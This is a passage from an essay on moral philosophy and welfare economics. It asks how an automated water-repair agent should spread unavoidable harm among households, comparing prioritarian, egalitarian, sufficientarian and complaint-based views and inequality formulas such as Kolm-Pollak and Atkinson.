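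It is easy to slip back into thinking about litres instead of wellbeing. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, admits that he first misread an example about rich people because he forgot that its figures measured welfare, not money. A similar problem arises with surveys. Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, cite two in which the average answers imply that it is worth taking about 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to someone half as rich. Because the questions were about income, the answers don't show whether people think a dollar does more good for a poorer person or think the same good counts for more when a poorer person receives it. The answers are therefore weak evidence that people care how wellbeing itself is spread.

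### Priority to the worse off

One reason to prefer Spread is that a loss matters more when it falls on someone who is badly off. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, calls this the Priority View, now usually known as prioritarianism: "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He stipulates that each unit is an equal benefit, so a rise from 99 to 100 helps a person as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Wellbeing then has diminishing moral importance, much as water has diminishing usefulness, but the Priority View allows no exceptions, unlike the empirical claim about water.

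If every household starts at 10, households under Spread lose only the units between 10 and 8, which matter least. Under Concentrated, A falls to 2, and the last units A loses would be the most valuable for the agent to protect. Prioritarians therefore rank Spread first, Neighbourhood second and Concentrated last.

The view leaves open how much priority the worse off should get, and Parfit thinks we can only use our judgement. The amount hardly matters when the total is fixed, because even slight priority breaks the tie, but it matters a great deal when sparing A would raise the total.

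Prioritarians do not object to inequality as such. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard even if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, A's fall to 2 would be just as bad even if A were the only household in town.

### Equality and levelling down

Strict egalitarians object to the gap between A and the others. In Temkin's version, it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Equality is one ideal among several, and total wellbeing also counts. If all four households start at 10, Spread leaves them all at 8. The total is the same as under the other plans but is shared more equally, so egalitarians can prefer Spread without deciding how much equality is worth. Wei (2026), in *Measure of Morality*, calls this dominance and illustrates it with two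 people who could have 3 each or 5 and 1.

The other two plans are harder to compare. Neighbourhood leaves the households at 6, 6, 10 and 10, and Concentrated leaves them at 2, 10, 10 and 10. Temkin distinguishes several aspects of inequality. The gap between the worst off and the average is 2 under Neighbourhood and 6 under Concentrated, but the total distance from the median is 8 under both. Wei finds it especially bad when one person bears all the disadvantage while everyone else does well. Someone who shares that reaction will rank Concentrated last.

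The best-known argument against egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. Suppose the agent has carried out Concentrated and could now cut the other three households to 2 as well. This would remove all the inequality, so if inequality is bad in itself, the change must be an improvement in at least one respect, even though three households lose and nobody gains. Many people find this absurd. Prioritarians avoid the objection because they see nothing good in the change.

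Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect, fairness, better than a world where half are. But he holds that it would still be wrong to blind the sighted, because equality is not all that matters. He traces the objection's appeal to a principle he calls the Slogan, that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse in some respect for someone. He challenges this principle by imagining an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints. The saints are as well off as they would be if the sinners fared badly, so the sinners' good fortune is worse for nobody, yet most people would still see something wrong with it.

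The saints and sinners example damages the Slogan more than it damages the levelling-down objection. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, offers a narrower principle that sets desert aside. On this principle, a feature of an outcome that makes someone worse off can count in the outcome's favour only to the extent that it makes someone else better off. That still rules out levelling down, and the saints and sinners are not a counterexample to it. Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan itself, arguing that rights and freedom matter because of what they do for people, while equality of outcome cannot be explained in that way. Temkin, adapting a point from Ingmar Persson, replies that prioritarians also value something besides the size of benefits, since they think a benefit improves the world more when it goes to someone worse off, even if that person gains no more than anyone else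 would have. That is true, but the improvements prioritarians value always benefit somebody. The disagreement is about whether unfairness is bad when removing it would help no one, and neither side has an argument that should persuade the other. Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive.

The objection does not change the ranking of the three plans. Their totals are equal, so whenever one household does worse under a different plan, another does better. The objection does matter to a designer whose agent can change the total. Parfit describes "moderate" egalitarians, who think that when an inequality is worse for nobody, the gains that come with it always outweigh it. They would prefer half the population at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but could still prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. An agent that ranked outcomes as moderates do would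 never have reason to cut off B, C and D merely to match A.

### Having enough

Sufficientarians think what matters is whether people have enough. *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* discusses an example from Harry Frankfurt, who made the view prominent. Ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, they all die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. A utilitarian would also save the eight, because the fifth unit does far more good than the first four. The example therefore shows that resources do not always have diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish a separate moral principle.

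Suppose the figures stand for wellbeing, each household starts at 10, and 9 is enough. Spread puts all four households below 9, Neighbourhood puts two below it, and Concentrated puts only A below it. Someone who wants as many households as possible to have enough would choose Concentrated.

Crisp's version also considers how far people fall short. Benefits to people below the threshold take absolute priority unless they are trivial, and they matter more the worse off the recipients are. Above the threshold, nobody has priority. With the threshold at 9, Spread leaves each household 1 unit short, 4 in all, while Concentrated leaves A 7 units short. Crisp's principle therefore favours Spread. If the threshold is 2, no household falls short under any plan, and all three tie, as they do for utilitarians.

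Crisp argues that priority for the worse off disappears once people are well enough off. He imagines giving fine wine either to 10 rich people, raising their wellbeing from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising theirs from 90 to 92, and he would choose the super-rich. But the super-rich gain a thousand times as much in total, so a prioritarian who gave the rich some extra weight would probably make the same choice. A fairer test would compare one rich person with one super-rich person.

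### Comparing complaints one by one

Some philosophers refuse to add up different people's losses. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and waiting until the match ends would leave him in pain for an hour. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

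John Taurek had gone further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). If a drug could save either one person or five others, he would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, so there is no fivefold loss to weigh against the single one. On this view, no one bears the total loss of 8 under Spread, but A does lose 8 under Concentrated.

One can compare the plans in pairs by asking how much each household would save if the agent chose one over the other.

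| Choice | Largest saving from the first plan | Largest saving from the second plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread or Concentrated | 6 (A) | 2 (B, C and D each) | Spread |
| Spread or Neighbourhood | 2 (A and B each) | 2 (C and D each) | Tie |
| Neighbourhood or Concentrated | 4 (A) | 4 (B) | Tie |

No penalty can reproduce these results, because a penalty gives each plan one number. If Spread ties with Neighbourhood and Neighbourhood ties with Concentrated, Spread must also tie with Concentrated. The difficulty disappears if a person's complaint is also stronger the worse off they would be. A would end up at 2 under Concentrated and B at 6 under Neighbourhood, so A's complaint is stronger and Neighbourhood is the better plan. By the same reasoning, Spread is better than Neighbourhood.

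Thomas Nagel suggested choosing the result that is least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable, which in practice gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Crisp objects that we would then have to give a chocolate to the person in the worst pain before relieving the almost equally serious pain of 1,000 others. This is a good objection to Nagel's rule, but it doesn't affect a view that also considers how much each person stands to gain, since each of the 1,000 would gain far more from relief than the worst-off person would from a chocolate.

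Alex Voorhoeve's limited aggregation (2014) is a compromise between adding up people's claims and refusing to add them. A person's claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. Weaker claims can combine against a stronger one, but only if each is strong enough relative to it. In the choice between Spread and Concentrated, A has 6 at stake and the three others have 2 each. If 2 is too little to count against 6, Spread is the better choice, even if 1,000 households each had to lose 2 to spare A. If 2 does count, the three smaller stakes add up to 6, equal to A's, and Spread is still better because A would otherwise be worse off than the others.

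### When an agent causes the harm

Most of these views began as accounts of how to share out benefits. Those that rank outcomes apply to harm unchanged. If it is bad for A to be at 2 while the others are at 10, it is equally bad whether a burst pipe or an agent put A there. Parfit contrasts such views with "deontic" ones, which concern what we ought to do. Some deontic views cover only the inequalities that we ourselves produce. If a gust of wind scattered goods that we were about to share equally, such a view might give us no reason to even things out afterwards. A repair agent's operator cannot claim this exemption, because the agent produces the distribution. People who see nothing wrong with natural inequality could therefore still insist on Spread, if only to rule out favouritism.

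Rawls objected that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by treating a loss to one person and a gain to another as if they fell within a single life. A household might accept one very bad week in return for several good ones, because it would enjoy the good weeks itself. Under Concentrated, A gets nothing in return for the losses that B, C and D avoid, but B, C and D also get nothing in return for their losses under Spread. Separateness is a reason not to treat the total as decisive, but preferring Spread also requires the view that A's larger loss gives A the stronger complaint.

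Many people also believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. This belief does not favor any of the plans, since the agent causes 8 units of harm in each. It matters when one of the distributions would happen anyway. Suppose a failing pipe is about to cause A 8 units of harm, and the agent can prevent this only by diverting water, which would leave every household 2 units worse off. The agent would then be harming B, C and D to help A. The totals are equal, so giving caused harm any extra weight makes diverting the water worse on a simple sum. A prioritarian who accepts the extra weight must balance it against A's greater need.

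Under a stricter rule, the agent would have to wrong as few people as possible. If every loss it causes is a wrong, whatever its size, the agent wrongs four households by choosing Spread and only one by choosing Concentrated. This would be a reason to choose Concentrated only for someone who thinks that causing a household a small disruption wrongs it as seriously as causing it a disaster.

Priority to the worse off also protects one person less than it might seem to. Fleurbaey and Zambrano start with equal incomes and ask how much one person may have to lose if another person's income can rise without limit. For a standard family of rules, the answer depends on a coefficient of inequality aversion. At 1 or below, the first person may lose everything. The loss can't exceed half at 2, or about 30% at 3. The protection shrinks as more people benefit. With a coefficient of 2, the person keeps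 at least half of their income when one other person benefits and at least a third when two do. By the same formula, 99 beneficiaries would reduce the guarantee to a hundredth. Scanlon's way of comparing complaints doesn't have this weakness, because adding viewers never strengthens the case for leaving Jones in pain.

### How the views rank the plans

With every household starting at 10, the rankings are as follows.

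| View | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | All three tie |
| Prioritarian | Spread, Neighbourhood, Concentrated |
| Egalitarian | Spread first, and usually Neighbourhood second |
| As many as possible have enough (threshold 9) | Concentrated, Neighbourhood, Spread |
| Crisp's sufficiency principle (threshold 9) | Spread, Neighbourhood, Concentrated |
| Complaints, by amount at stake | Spread beats Concentrated, other pairs tie |
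| Complaints, by amount at stake and how badly off | Spread, Neighbourhood, Concentrated |

Of these views, only the one that counts how many households have enough ranks Concentrated above Spread. None of them treats the fact that A and B live near each other as a reason against Neighbourhood.

The agreement on Spread depends on everyone starting at the same level. Suppose A starts at 18 and the others at 10. Concentrated brings everyone to 10, while Spread leaves A at 16 and the others at 8. Egalitarians and prioritarians now prefer Concentrated. Someone who compares complaints only by the amount at stake still prefers Spread, because A would lose 6 more under Concentrated and nobody else would save more than 2. That person can choose from the list of losses alone, but egalitarians and prioritarians also need to know the starting levels.

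## Which formulas rank distributions of harm?

We assume for now that all four households start from the same level, so a list of losses is enough to rank the plans. The agent needs an aggregation rule, a formula that turns a list such as (8, 0, 0, 0) into one number, lower for better plans. Economists have worked on the same problem for incomes for decades, and much of what they found carries over to harm. But putting harms directly into an income formula can reverse its ranking.

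### Four requirements

Economists usually start from properties that a rule should have and then look for formulas that have them. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, do this for pollution. Four properties matter most here:

1. Anonymity: swapping which person bears which loss leaves the score unchanged.
2. Less harm is better: if someone loses less and nobody loses more, the score improves.
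3. The transfer principle: moving harm from a more harmed person to a less harmed one, without reversing their positions, improves the score.
4. Independence from unaffected people: if someone loses the same amount under two plans, that amount makes no difference to which plan ranks higher.

Anonymity rules out group labels, and it rules out the caring coefficients described earlier unless everyone has the same one.

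The transfer principle, which utilitarians reject, determines the order of the three plans. Moving 4 units of harm from A to B turns Concentrated into Neighbourhood. Moving 2 more from A to C and 2 from B to D turns Neighbourhood into Spread. Each move is an improvement by this principle, so every rule that satisfies it puts Spread first and Concentrated last.

Part of the case for independence is practical. A repair agent can't know how much harm everyone in the country has suffered this year. If its rule satisfies independence, the agent can leave out anyone whose loss is the same whatever it does.

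### Five rules on the water network

| Rule | Spread | Neighbourhood | Concentrated | Requirements it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 8 | Transfer principle |
| Maximum | 2 | 4 | 8 | All but anonymity |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 32 | 64 | None |
| Rank-weighted sum | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | Independence |
| Kolm-Pollak, κ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 5.33 | None |

The maximum puts the plans in the right order but ignores everyone except the most harmed household. It gives (8, 7, 7, 7) the same score as (8, 0, 0, 0), so once A had lost 8, the agent would have no reason to spare the others. Comparing the second-largest losses, then the third-largest, and so on would break such ties. That ordering meets all four requirements, but no single number can reproduce it, so it can't serve as a penalty. It would also give the most harmed person absolute priority, which Crisp objected to.

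The rank-weighted sum is the generalised Gini mentioned earlier, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from the largest loss to the smallest. This rule breaks independence. Suppose the agent can either take 6 from A, or take 4 from A and 3 from B. If C and D lose nothing, the scores are 2.4 and 2.5, so the agent takes 6 from A. If C will lose 5 either way, the scores become 3.9 and 3.8, and the agent switches, although nothing has changed for A or B. Someone who thinks a loss is worse when others have lost less may accept this, but the agent then has to know C's loss.

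The ordinary Gini coefficient differs because it doesn't measure how much harm there is. It is 0 for Spread, 0.5 for Neighbourhood and 0.75 for Concentrated, but it is also 0 if every household loses 8. An agent penalised by the coefficient alone would therefore have a reason to level down, increasing the smaller losses to match the larger ones. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of its use in choosing sites for public facilities in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*. The coefficient can rank a plan that leaves everyone equally far from a facility above one with shorter but unequal distances.

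The sum of squares meets all four requirements, but it responds equally to inequality among the badly harmed and inequality among the barely harmed. Evening out losses of 8 and 6 to 7 and 7 lowers the score by 2, and so does evening out losses of 2 and 0 to 1 and 1. Sheriff and Maguire also want a rule to respond more to the first change, a property they call the diminishing transfer principle. A sum of cubes and the Kolm-Pollak rule both have this property.

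### The equally distributed equivalent

The equally distributed equivalent is easier to interpret than a score of 64. It is the loss that would be as bad as the actual distribution if every household bore it. For squared losses, it is the square root of their average, which gives 2, 2.83 and 4. By this rule, Concentrated is as bad as every household losing 4.

The Kolm-Pollak equivalent, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, uses exponentials instead of squares:

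(1/κ) · ln(average of exp(κ · harm))

For Concentrated, with κ at 0.5, A contributes exp(4), or 54.6, and the other three households contribute 1 each. The average is 14.4, its logarithm is 2.67, and dividing by 0.5 gives 5.33. The exponential makes each further unit of harm to a person count about 1.65 times as much as the one before, and the logarithm and division convert the result back into units of harm.

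The number κ sets the strength of the aversion to inequality. When κ is near zero, the equivalent is close to the average loss, and as κ grows, the equivalent approaches the largest loss.

| κ | Spread | Neighbourhood | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.87 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.61 |

The order of the three plans is the same in every row, so κ affects the ranking only when totals differ. Suppose a fourth plan takes 3 from every household, 12 in all. With κ at 0.1, Concentrated is better because it scores 2.67 and the fourth plan scores 3. Once κ exceeds about 0.14, the fourth plan is better, even though it does 50% more total harm.

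To use the equivalent as a penalty, a designer can multiply it by the number of people, so that it matches the ordinary total when everyone loses the same amount. With κ at 0.5, the penalties for the three plans are 8, 11.5 and 21.3. But the logarithm creates a problem when the agent weighs harm against its task. Taking 4 from B adds 7.6 to the penalty if nobody else has lost anything, but only 0.8 if A has already lost 8. A's loss still doesn't affect how the formula ranks distributions of harm among the others, but once the agent has harmed someone badly, harming others adds little to the penalty, much as under relative reachability. Penalising the sum of the exponentials, without the logarithm, avoids this, because a given harm to one person then adds the same amount whatever has happened to the others.

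### Why an income formula goes wrong

Anthony Atkinson proposed the best-known equivalent for incomes in 1970. It has its own parameter for inequality aversion, and when that parameter is 1, the equivalent is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n incomes. A single income of zero makes the result zero. This is harsh, but a zero income should lower the result, since a person with no income is the worst off.

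When the geometric mean is applied to losses, the people who are best off have the zeros. The mean is 2 for Spread and 0 for both Neighbourhood and Concentrated, so an agent minimising it would treat taking 8 from A as harmless. The ranking is still wrong without zeros. If every household loses 1 more, the geometric means are 3.00 for Spread, 2.24 for Neighbourhood and 1.73 for Concentrated, which is exactly the reverse of the right order.

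Researchers have nevertheless applied Atkinson's formula to harm. *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis* (Levy, Chemerynski and Tuchmann, 2006) recommends Atkinson's index for weighing the health benefits of pollution control against their distribution. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the equivalent to the average, and it measures only inequality. It correctly treats Spread as perfectly equal, but its emphasis is wrong for harm because it responds most to low values, which here are the smallest losses. With losses of 1, 3, 8 and 10, evening out the two smallest raises the geometric mean by about 7%, while evening out the two largest raises it by 0.3%.

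Sheriff and Maguire considered several quick repairs:

- Writing harms as negative incomes fails because the formula is undefined for many negative numbers and perverse for others.
- Using reciprocals, so that a small harm becomes a large good, still rewards concentration if the aversion parameter is below 2.
- Subtracting each harm from a high benchmark makes the answer depend on the benchmark.

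The last failure occurs when a change in the benchmark reverses the ranking. With a benchmark of 10, Concentrated leaves four people with 2, 10, 10 and 10, which has a geometric mean of 6.69. Taking 3 from everyone gives a geometric mean of 7, so that plan ranks higher. With a benchmark of 100, the same losses give 97.9 for Concentrated and 97 for the other plan, so Concentrated ranks higher.

The repair that works is to raise each harm to a power greater than 1, such as 2, average the results, and then take the corresponding root. This version satisfies the four requirements and, as in Atkinson's original, multiplying everyone's harm by the same factor never changes a ranking.

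### Cox's objection and the reply

Cox (2012), in *Why Income Inequality Indexes Do Not Apply to Health Risks*, argued that applying inequality indexes to health risks is incoherent and has no proven value to policymakers. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, replied that several of these criticisms were correct but justified using different formulas rather than abandoning the practice.

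One criticism of Atkinson's index is that it depends only on the ratios between risks. Two people with death risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 count as exactly as unequal as two people with risks of 1 and 0.2, because both ratios are five to one, even though one person in the second pair is certain to die. Changing the power doesn't help. Squaring, for example, makes the equivalent risk 20% higher than the average for both pairs.

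Sheriff and Maguire therefore recommend the Kolm-Pollak equivalent, which responds to absolute differences. With κ at 0.5, inequality adds about 0.04 to the average risk for the second pair and roughly a millionth of that for the first. Adding the same amount to everyone's harm raises the equivalent by exactly that amount, so an analyst can rank plans without knowing a background risk that everyone shares.

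Another criticism is that Atkinson's index can reverse its ranking of two policies when the analyst enters chances of survival instead of death risks. The facts are the same, so the ranking should be too. Health economists call this requirement the mirror property. Sheriff and Maguire state it for equivalents: if a list of death risks is as bad as everyone facing a risk of p, the matching list of survival chances should be as good as everyone having a chance of 1 − p.

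The Kolm-Pollak equivalent passes. Let T be the most wellbeing anyone can have, and let h be a person's harm, so that T − h is what they have left. For a good, the Kolm-Pollak equivalent is

−(1/κ) · ln(average of exp(−κ · (T − h)))

Each exponential equals exp(−κT) · exp(κh). The first factor is the same for everyone, so it comes out of the average, and the whole expression becomes

T − (1/κ) · ln(average of exp(κh))

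which is T minus the equivalent for harm. If each household starts at 10, Concentrated leaves the town as badly off as if everyone had 4.67, and 10 − 5.33 is 4.67. A designer can therefore reward an agent for the wellbeing people keep or penalise it for the harm they suffer, and get the same choices.

No Atkinson-style equivalent can satisfy the mirror property for every ceiling T. Lowering everyone's harm by 1 produces the same list of remaining wellbeing as leaving the harms alone and raising the ceiling by 1. By the mirror property, raising the ceiling raises the equivalent of what people have left by exactly 1, so lowering everyone's harm must lower the equivalent harm by exactly 1. But when harms fall from (9, 1, 1, 1) to (8, 0, 0, 0), the squared version falls by only 0.58, from 4.58 to 4.

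Rank-weighted sums also have the mirror property if their weights add up to 1, and so does the plain average. Kolm-Pollak stands out because it combines the property with independence and an aversion to inequality. Sheriff and Maguire admit there is little evidence on whether people's preferences follow absolute or proportional differences, so they argue mainly from consistency.

Their reply answers the objections to the formula better than those to the data. Cox also wanted comparisons to reflect the many dimensions of risk and how they change over time. The Kolm-Pollak equivalent covers one outcome at a time and assumes that people are otherwise alike. It can compare pollution in a poor district with pollution in a rich one, but it doesn't account for the poverty. Harper, Ruder and colleagues (2013), in *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses*,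 add that people can't transfer health risks to each other as they can money. This matters less for choosing between plans, because the transfer principle compares two distributions and does not require anyone to turn one into the other.

### How much aversion?

κ is not a pure number, which makes it hard to choose. If a designer starts recording harm in units half as large, every figure doubles, and leaving κ at 0.5 has the same effect as raising it to 1 on the old scale. To keep the agent's priorities the same, the designer must halve κ.

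Sheriff and Maguire get round this by starting from an elasticity, which does not depend on units. An elasticity of 0.5 means that when a person's harm rises by 1%, the weight on any further harm to them rises by 0.5%. Under Kolm-Pollak, the elasticity varies with the amount of harm, so they choose the κ that comes closest to the target overall:

κ = elasticity · (sum of harms) / (sum of squared harms)

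The sums include the harms from all the options, because scores calculated with a different κ for each option could not be compared. For the three water plans, the harms add up to 24 and their squares to 112, so an elasticity of 0.5 gives a κ of about 0.11.

They tested this on a US rule limiting formaldehyde, which causes cancer, in pressed-wood products. Without the rule, the average risk was 1.22 fatal cancers per million people, and the equivalent, at an elasticity of 0.5, was 1.35. The proposed rule lowered the equivalent to 1.29, and a stricter one lowered it to 1.14. Elasticities of 0.25 and 0.75 gave the same order. These options were easy to rank because stricter rules lowered both the average risk and the inequality.

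When a more equal distribution would mean more total harm, the designer has to decide how much extra harm to accept. In *Preferences for Equality in Environmental Outcomes*, Cropper, Krupnick and Raich (2016) put this question to survey respondents, using risks of cancer and lung disease. The mean respondent would accept a 22% higher average risk, and so 22% more expected cases, if everyone faced the same risk, but would give up only 5% of average income to make incomes equal. They used different methods for health and income, and such methods are known to produce quite different estimates, so part of the gap may come from the methods.

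A figure of 22% doesn't determine κ by itself, because how much someone will give up for equality depends on how unequal the alternative is. It would imply a κ of about 0.23 if respondents had been judging something as unequal as Neighbourhood, and about 0.07 if it were as unequal as Concentrated. Sheriff and Maguire cite elasticities from the same survey, with a mean of 0.72 and a median of 2.8. For the water plans, these give κ values of about 0.15 and 0.6, which make Concentrated as bad as every household losing 3.1 or 5.7, respectively. An agent choosing between Concentrated and a plan that takes 4 from every household would pick Concentrated at the mean elasticity and the other plan at the median.

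The survey also found that 30% of respondents always preferred equal health risks, even when the unequal distribution would have made everyone better off. No value of κ can represent their preferences, because they reject the requirement that less harm is better. A designer who keeps that requirement, as most egalitarian philosophers would, is overruling these respondents.

### Aversion that changes with circumstances

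A fixed κ also implies that inequality aversion stays the same when everyone's situation gets worse by an equal amount. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) starts from hospital practice, where that aversion does change. In normal times doctors tend to treat the sickest first, but crisis guidelines call for saving as many lives as possible, even if the sickest lose out.

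Switching between two rules at a welfare threshold can lead to contradiction. Suppose there is one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 10% and 50%. The ventilator doubles either chance. The utilitarian rule gives it to the stronger patient, for an average chance of 55%. Another rule gives it to the weaker patient, to maximise the lower of the two chances, which becomes 20%. Suppose also that the utilitarian rule applies when welfare is below 40%, and the other rule applies otherwise. Following the utilitarian rule produces welfare of 55%, which is above the threshold, so that rule should not have applied. Following the other rule produces welfare of 20%, which is below the threshold, so that rule should not have applied either.

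Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the welfare level that sets the rule to be the level that results from it. In their simplest version, with outcomes between 0 and 1, welfare v solves

v = (1 − v) · average + v · lowest

so the worst-off person's share of the weight grows with welfare itself. Solving for v gives average / (1 + average − lowest). For the two patients, that is 0.38 if the stronger one gets the ventilator and 0.30 if the weaker one does, so the stronger one gets it. In a larger population with ventilators for half the patients, the rule treats the frailest first as long as they make up less than about 19% of patients, and switches to the strongest above that.

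Echenique and colleagues also analyse the reverse case, where priority for the worst off grows as welfare falls. They connect it with governments that shifted school spending towards vulnerable pupils during crises. They prove that both patterns are coherent, so a designer still has to choose between them. Both rules give up independence from unaffected people, because everyone's wellbeing affects how much weight the worst off receive, so even a local repair agent would need to know how the whole society was doing.

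### Uses in computing and AI

In some problems, optimising the exponentials takes almost no more computation than optimising a sum. Horton and colleagues assign each residential area to one facility and minimise the Kolm-Pollak equivalent of the distances people travel. The logarithm doesn't affect which assignment is best, and the computer can calculate the exponential for every possible pairing beforehand, which leaves an ordinary weighted sum to minimise. They solved cases for the largest US cities, including one for New York with more than 200 million yes-or-no variables.

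An agent that has to learn people's needs as it goes can use these rules too. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) gives an algorithm for handing out a few resources in each round to people who benefit by unknown amounts. The algorithm keeps an optimistic estimate of each person's benefit, picks the allocation that would be best if those estimates were correct, and updates them from what it observes. Its average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero over time, whether the designer chooses a Kolm, an Atkinson-type or a rank-weighted rule. The Kolm and Atkinson-type rules allow a separate weight for each person, and they satisfy anonymity only if all the weights are equal.

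*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, into an index of how concentrated each type of harm is among stakeholders. The researchers applied it to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. The index requires a ranking of stakeholder groups by severity. Their illustrative ranking of nine groups puts artists lowest, vulnerable groups seventh, government eighth and the general public highest. Political and economic harm had the highest score of any category, at 0.85, and financial and business harm had the lowest, at 0.51.

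The index's formula reduces to the average rank of the groups harmed, minus a half, all divided by the number of groups, so it does not measure concentration in the sense used here. If every incident of some type harmed only artists, the harm could hardly be more concentrated, but the index would be about 0.06, its lowest possible value. It would be 0.94 if every incident harmed only the general public. The index is also not anonymous, since swapping two groups' harms changes the result. Vei and colleagues found that the order of the categories barely changed when they swapped up to five pairs of neighbouring groups in the ranking. But when they allowed any ranking, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so the results depend heavily on who ranks the groups.

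In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) measure how concentrated harm is across prompts rather than people. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 language models. Three other models, or in some cases the tested models themselves, scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. The main statistic is the average score on the worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts. It can reverse a ranking based on the average over all prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower overall average than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.45 against 0.46, but a higher average on its worst prompts, 3.78 against 3.50.

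A model whose 45 worst answers all demean the same group can get the same result as one whose worst answers are spread over many groups. Abhishek and colleagues therefore say that SHARP doesn't guarantee fairness across a population. The same statistic could instead average the losses of the most harmed 5% of people. That would be a rank-weighted sum that gives everyone else no weight, and in a town of four households it would equal the largest loss.

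## From what starting point, and over what period, should harm be counted?

The formulas above rank lists of losses on the assumption that every household starts at the same level and the agent acts only once. Neither assumption holds in a real town. Two designers can therefore get opposite rankings from the same formula if one enters what people lose and the other enters what they have left, or if one adds up losses over a night and the other over a month.

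### Losses or resulting levels

Suppose household A starts at 20 and household B at 10, and the agent has to take 8 from one of them. If it scores only losses, any anonymous rule rates the two choices equally. To give priority to the worse off, the agent has to score levels. A simple way is to value each household at the square root of its level.

| Who loses 8 | Level | Value | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
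| A | 20 to 12 | 4.47 to 3.46 | 1.01 |
| B | 10 to 2 | 3.16 to 1.41 | 1.75 |

The agent now takes the 8 from A. It would do so even if the alternative were to take only 6 from B, because the penalty for that would be 1.16. With a sum of squared losses, the penalty would be lower for taking the 6 from B, since 36 is less than 64.

When all households start at the same level, the Kolm-Pollak formula leads to the same choices whether it is applied to losses or to levels. When their starting levels differ, the two versions can lead to different choices. In the version for levels, each household contributes exp(−κ · level), which equals exp(−κ · start) · exp(κ · loss), so scoring levels is the same as scoring losses with an extra weight of exp(−κ · start) on each household. With κ at 0.5, B's weight is 148 times A's, and the agent would take 8 from A rather than 0.7 from B. A designer who chose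 κ for losses should therefore not reuse it for levels.

There are still good reasons to score losses rather than levels. A repair agent can often measure what it changes, but it rarely knows how well off people are. An agent that scores levels also has a reason to redistribute. Moving 5 from A to B leaves both at 15 and raises the sum of square roots from 7.63 to 7.75, so the agent would improve its score even if no pipe needed repair. The designer can prevent this by counting the value households lose and giving no credit for the value others gain. The agent would then steer unavoidable harm away from the worse off without trying to correct existing inequalities.

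Machine-learning researchers face the same choice when they study decisions that change people's prospects, such as loans. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) notes that measures of long-term fairness typically compare where different groups end up, and proposes comparing their average gains instead. If one group rises from 10 to 13 and another from 20 to 23, both gain 3, but the gap between them is still 10.

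### When gains cancel losses

Giving no credit for any gain is too strict when the same household bears the loss and gets the gain. Suppose the agent shuts off household A's water for a day to replace a pipe, which lowers A's utility by 8, and the new pipe raises it by 10 over the next year. Few people would say that the agent harmed A. Under the definition by Richens and colleagues, it did not, provided that the utilities cover the whole year. If the agent computes harm day by day, it records 8 on the first day and ignores the later benefit. Each household's gains and losses therefore have to be added up before the formula discards net gains.

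If the gain of 10 goes to B, the total still rises by 2, but A gets nothing for the loss. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for such cases that doesn't require comparing people's happiness. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, explains that the winners don't actually have to pay. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the English Corn Laws. The repeal harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question, not one for economists.

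The economics website Econlib gives the example of a dam that supplies power to a region's towns but floods a valley's arable land, leaving the farmers only their hillside sheep runs. The dam passes the compensation test if the townspeople could compensate the farmers, pay for the dam and still have something left over. One objection is that compensation doesn't help the farmers unless someone actually pays it. If the townspeople do pay, and no farmer ends up worse off, anyone can approve of the dam without the test, so the test makes a difference only when some losers remain worse off.

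Passing the Kaldor-Hicks test shows that the gains are large enough for a government to compensate the losers if it chooses to, and Hicks urged reformers to say what form compensation should take. A repair agent usually can't tax B, who gains, to pay A, who loses, so its designer should count only compensation that A receives. If the water company takes enough off A's bill to make up for the loss, the loss and the gain both fall on A, so the harm is zero.

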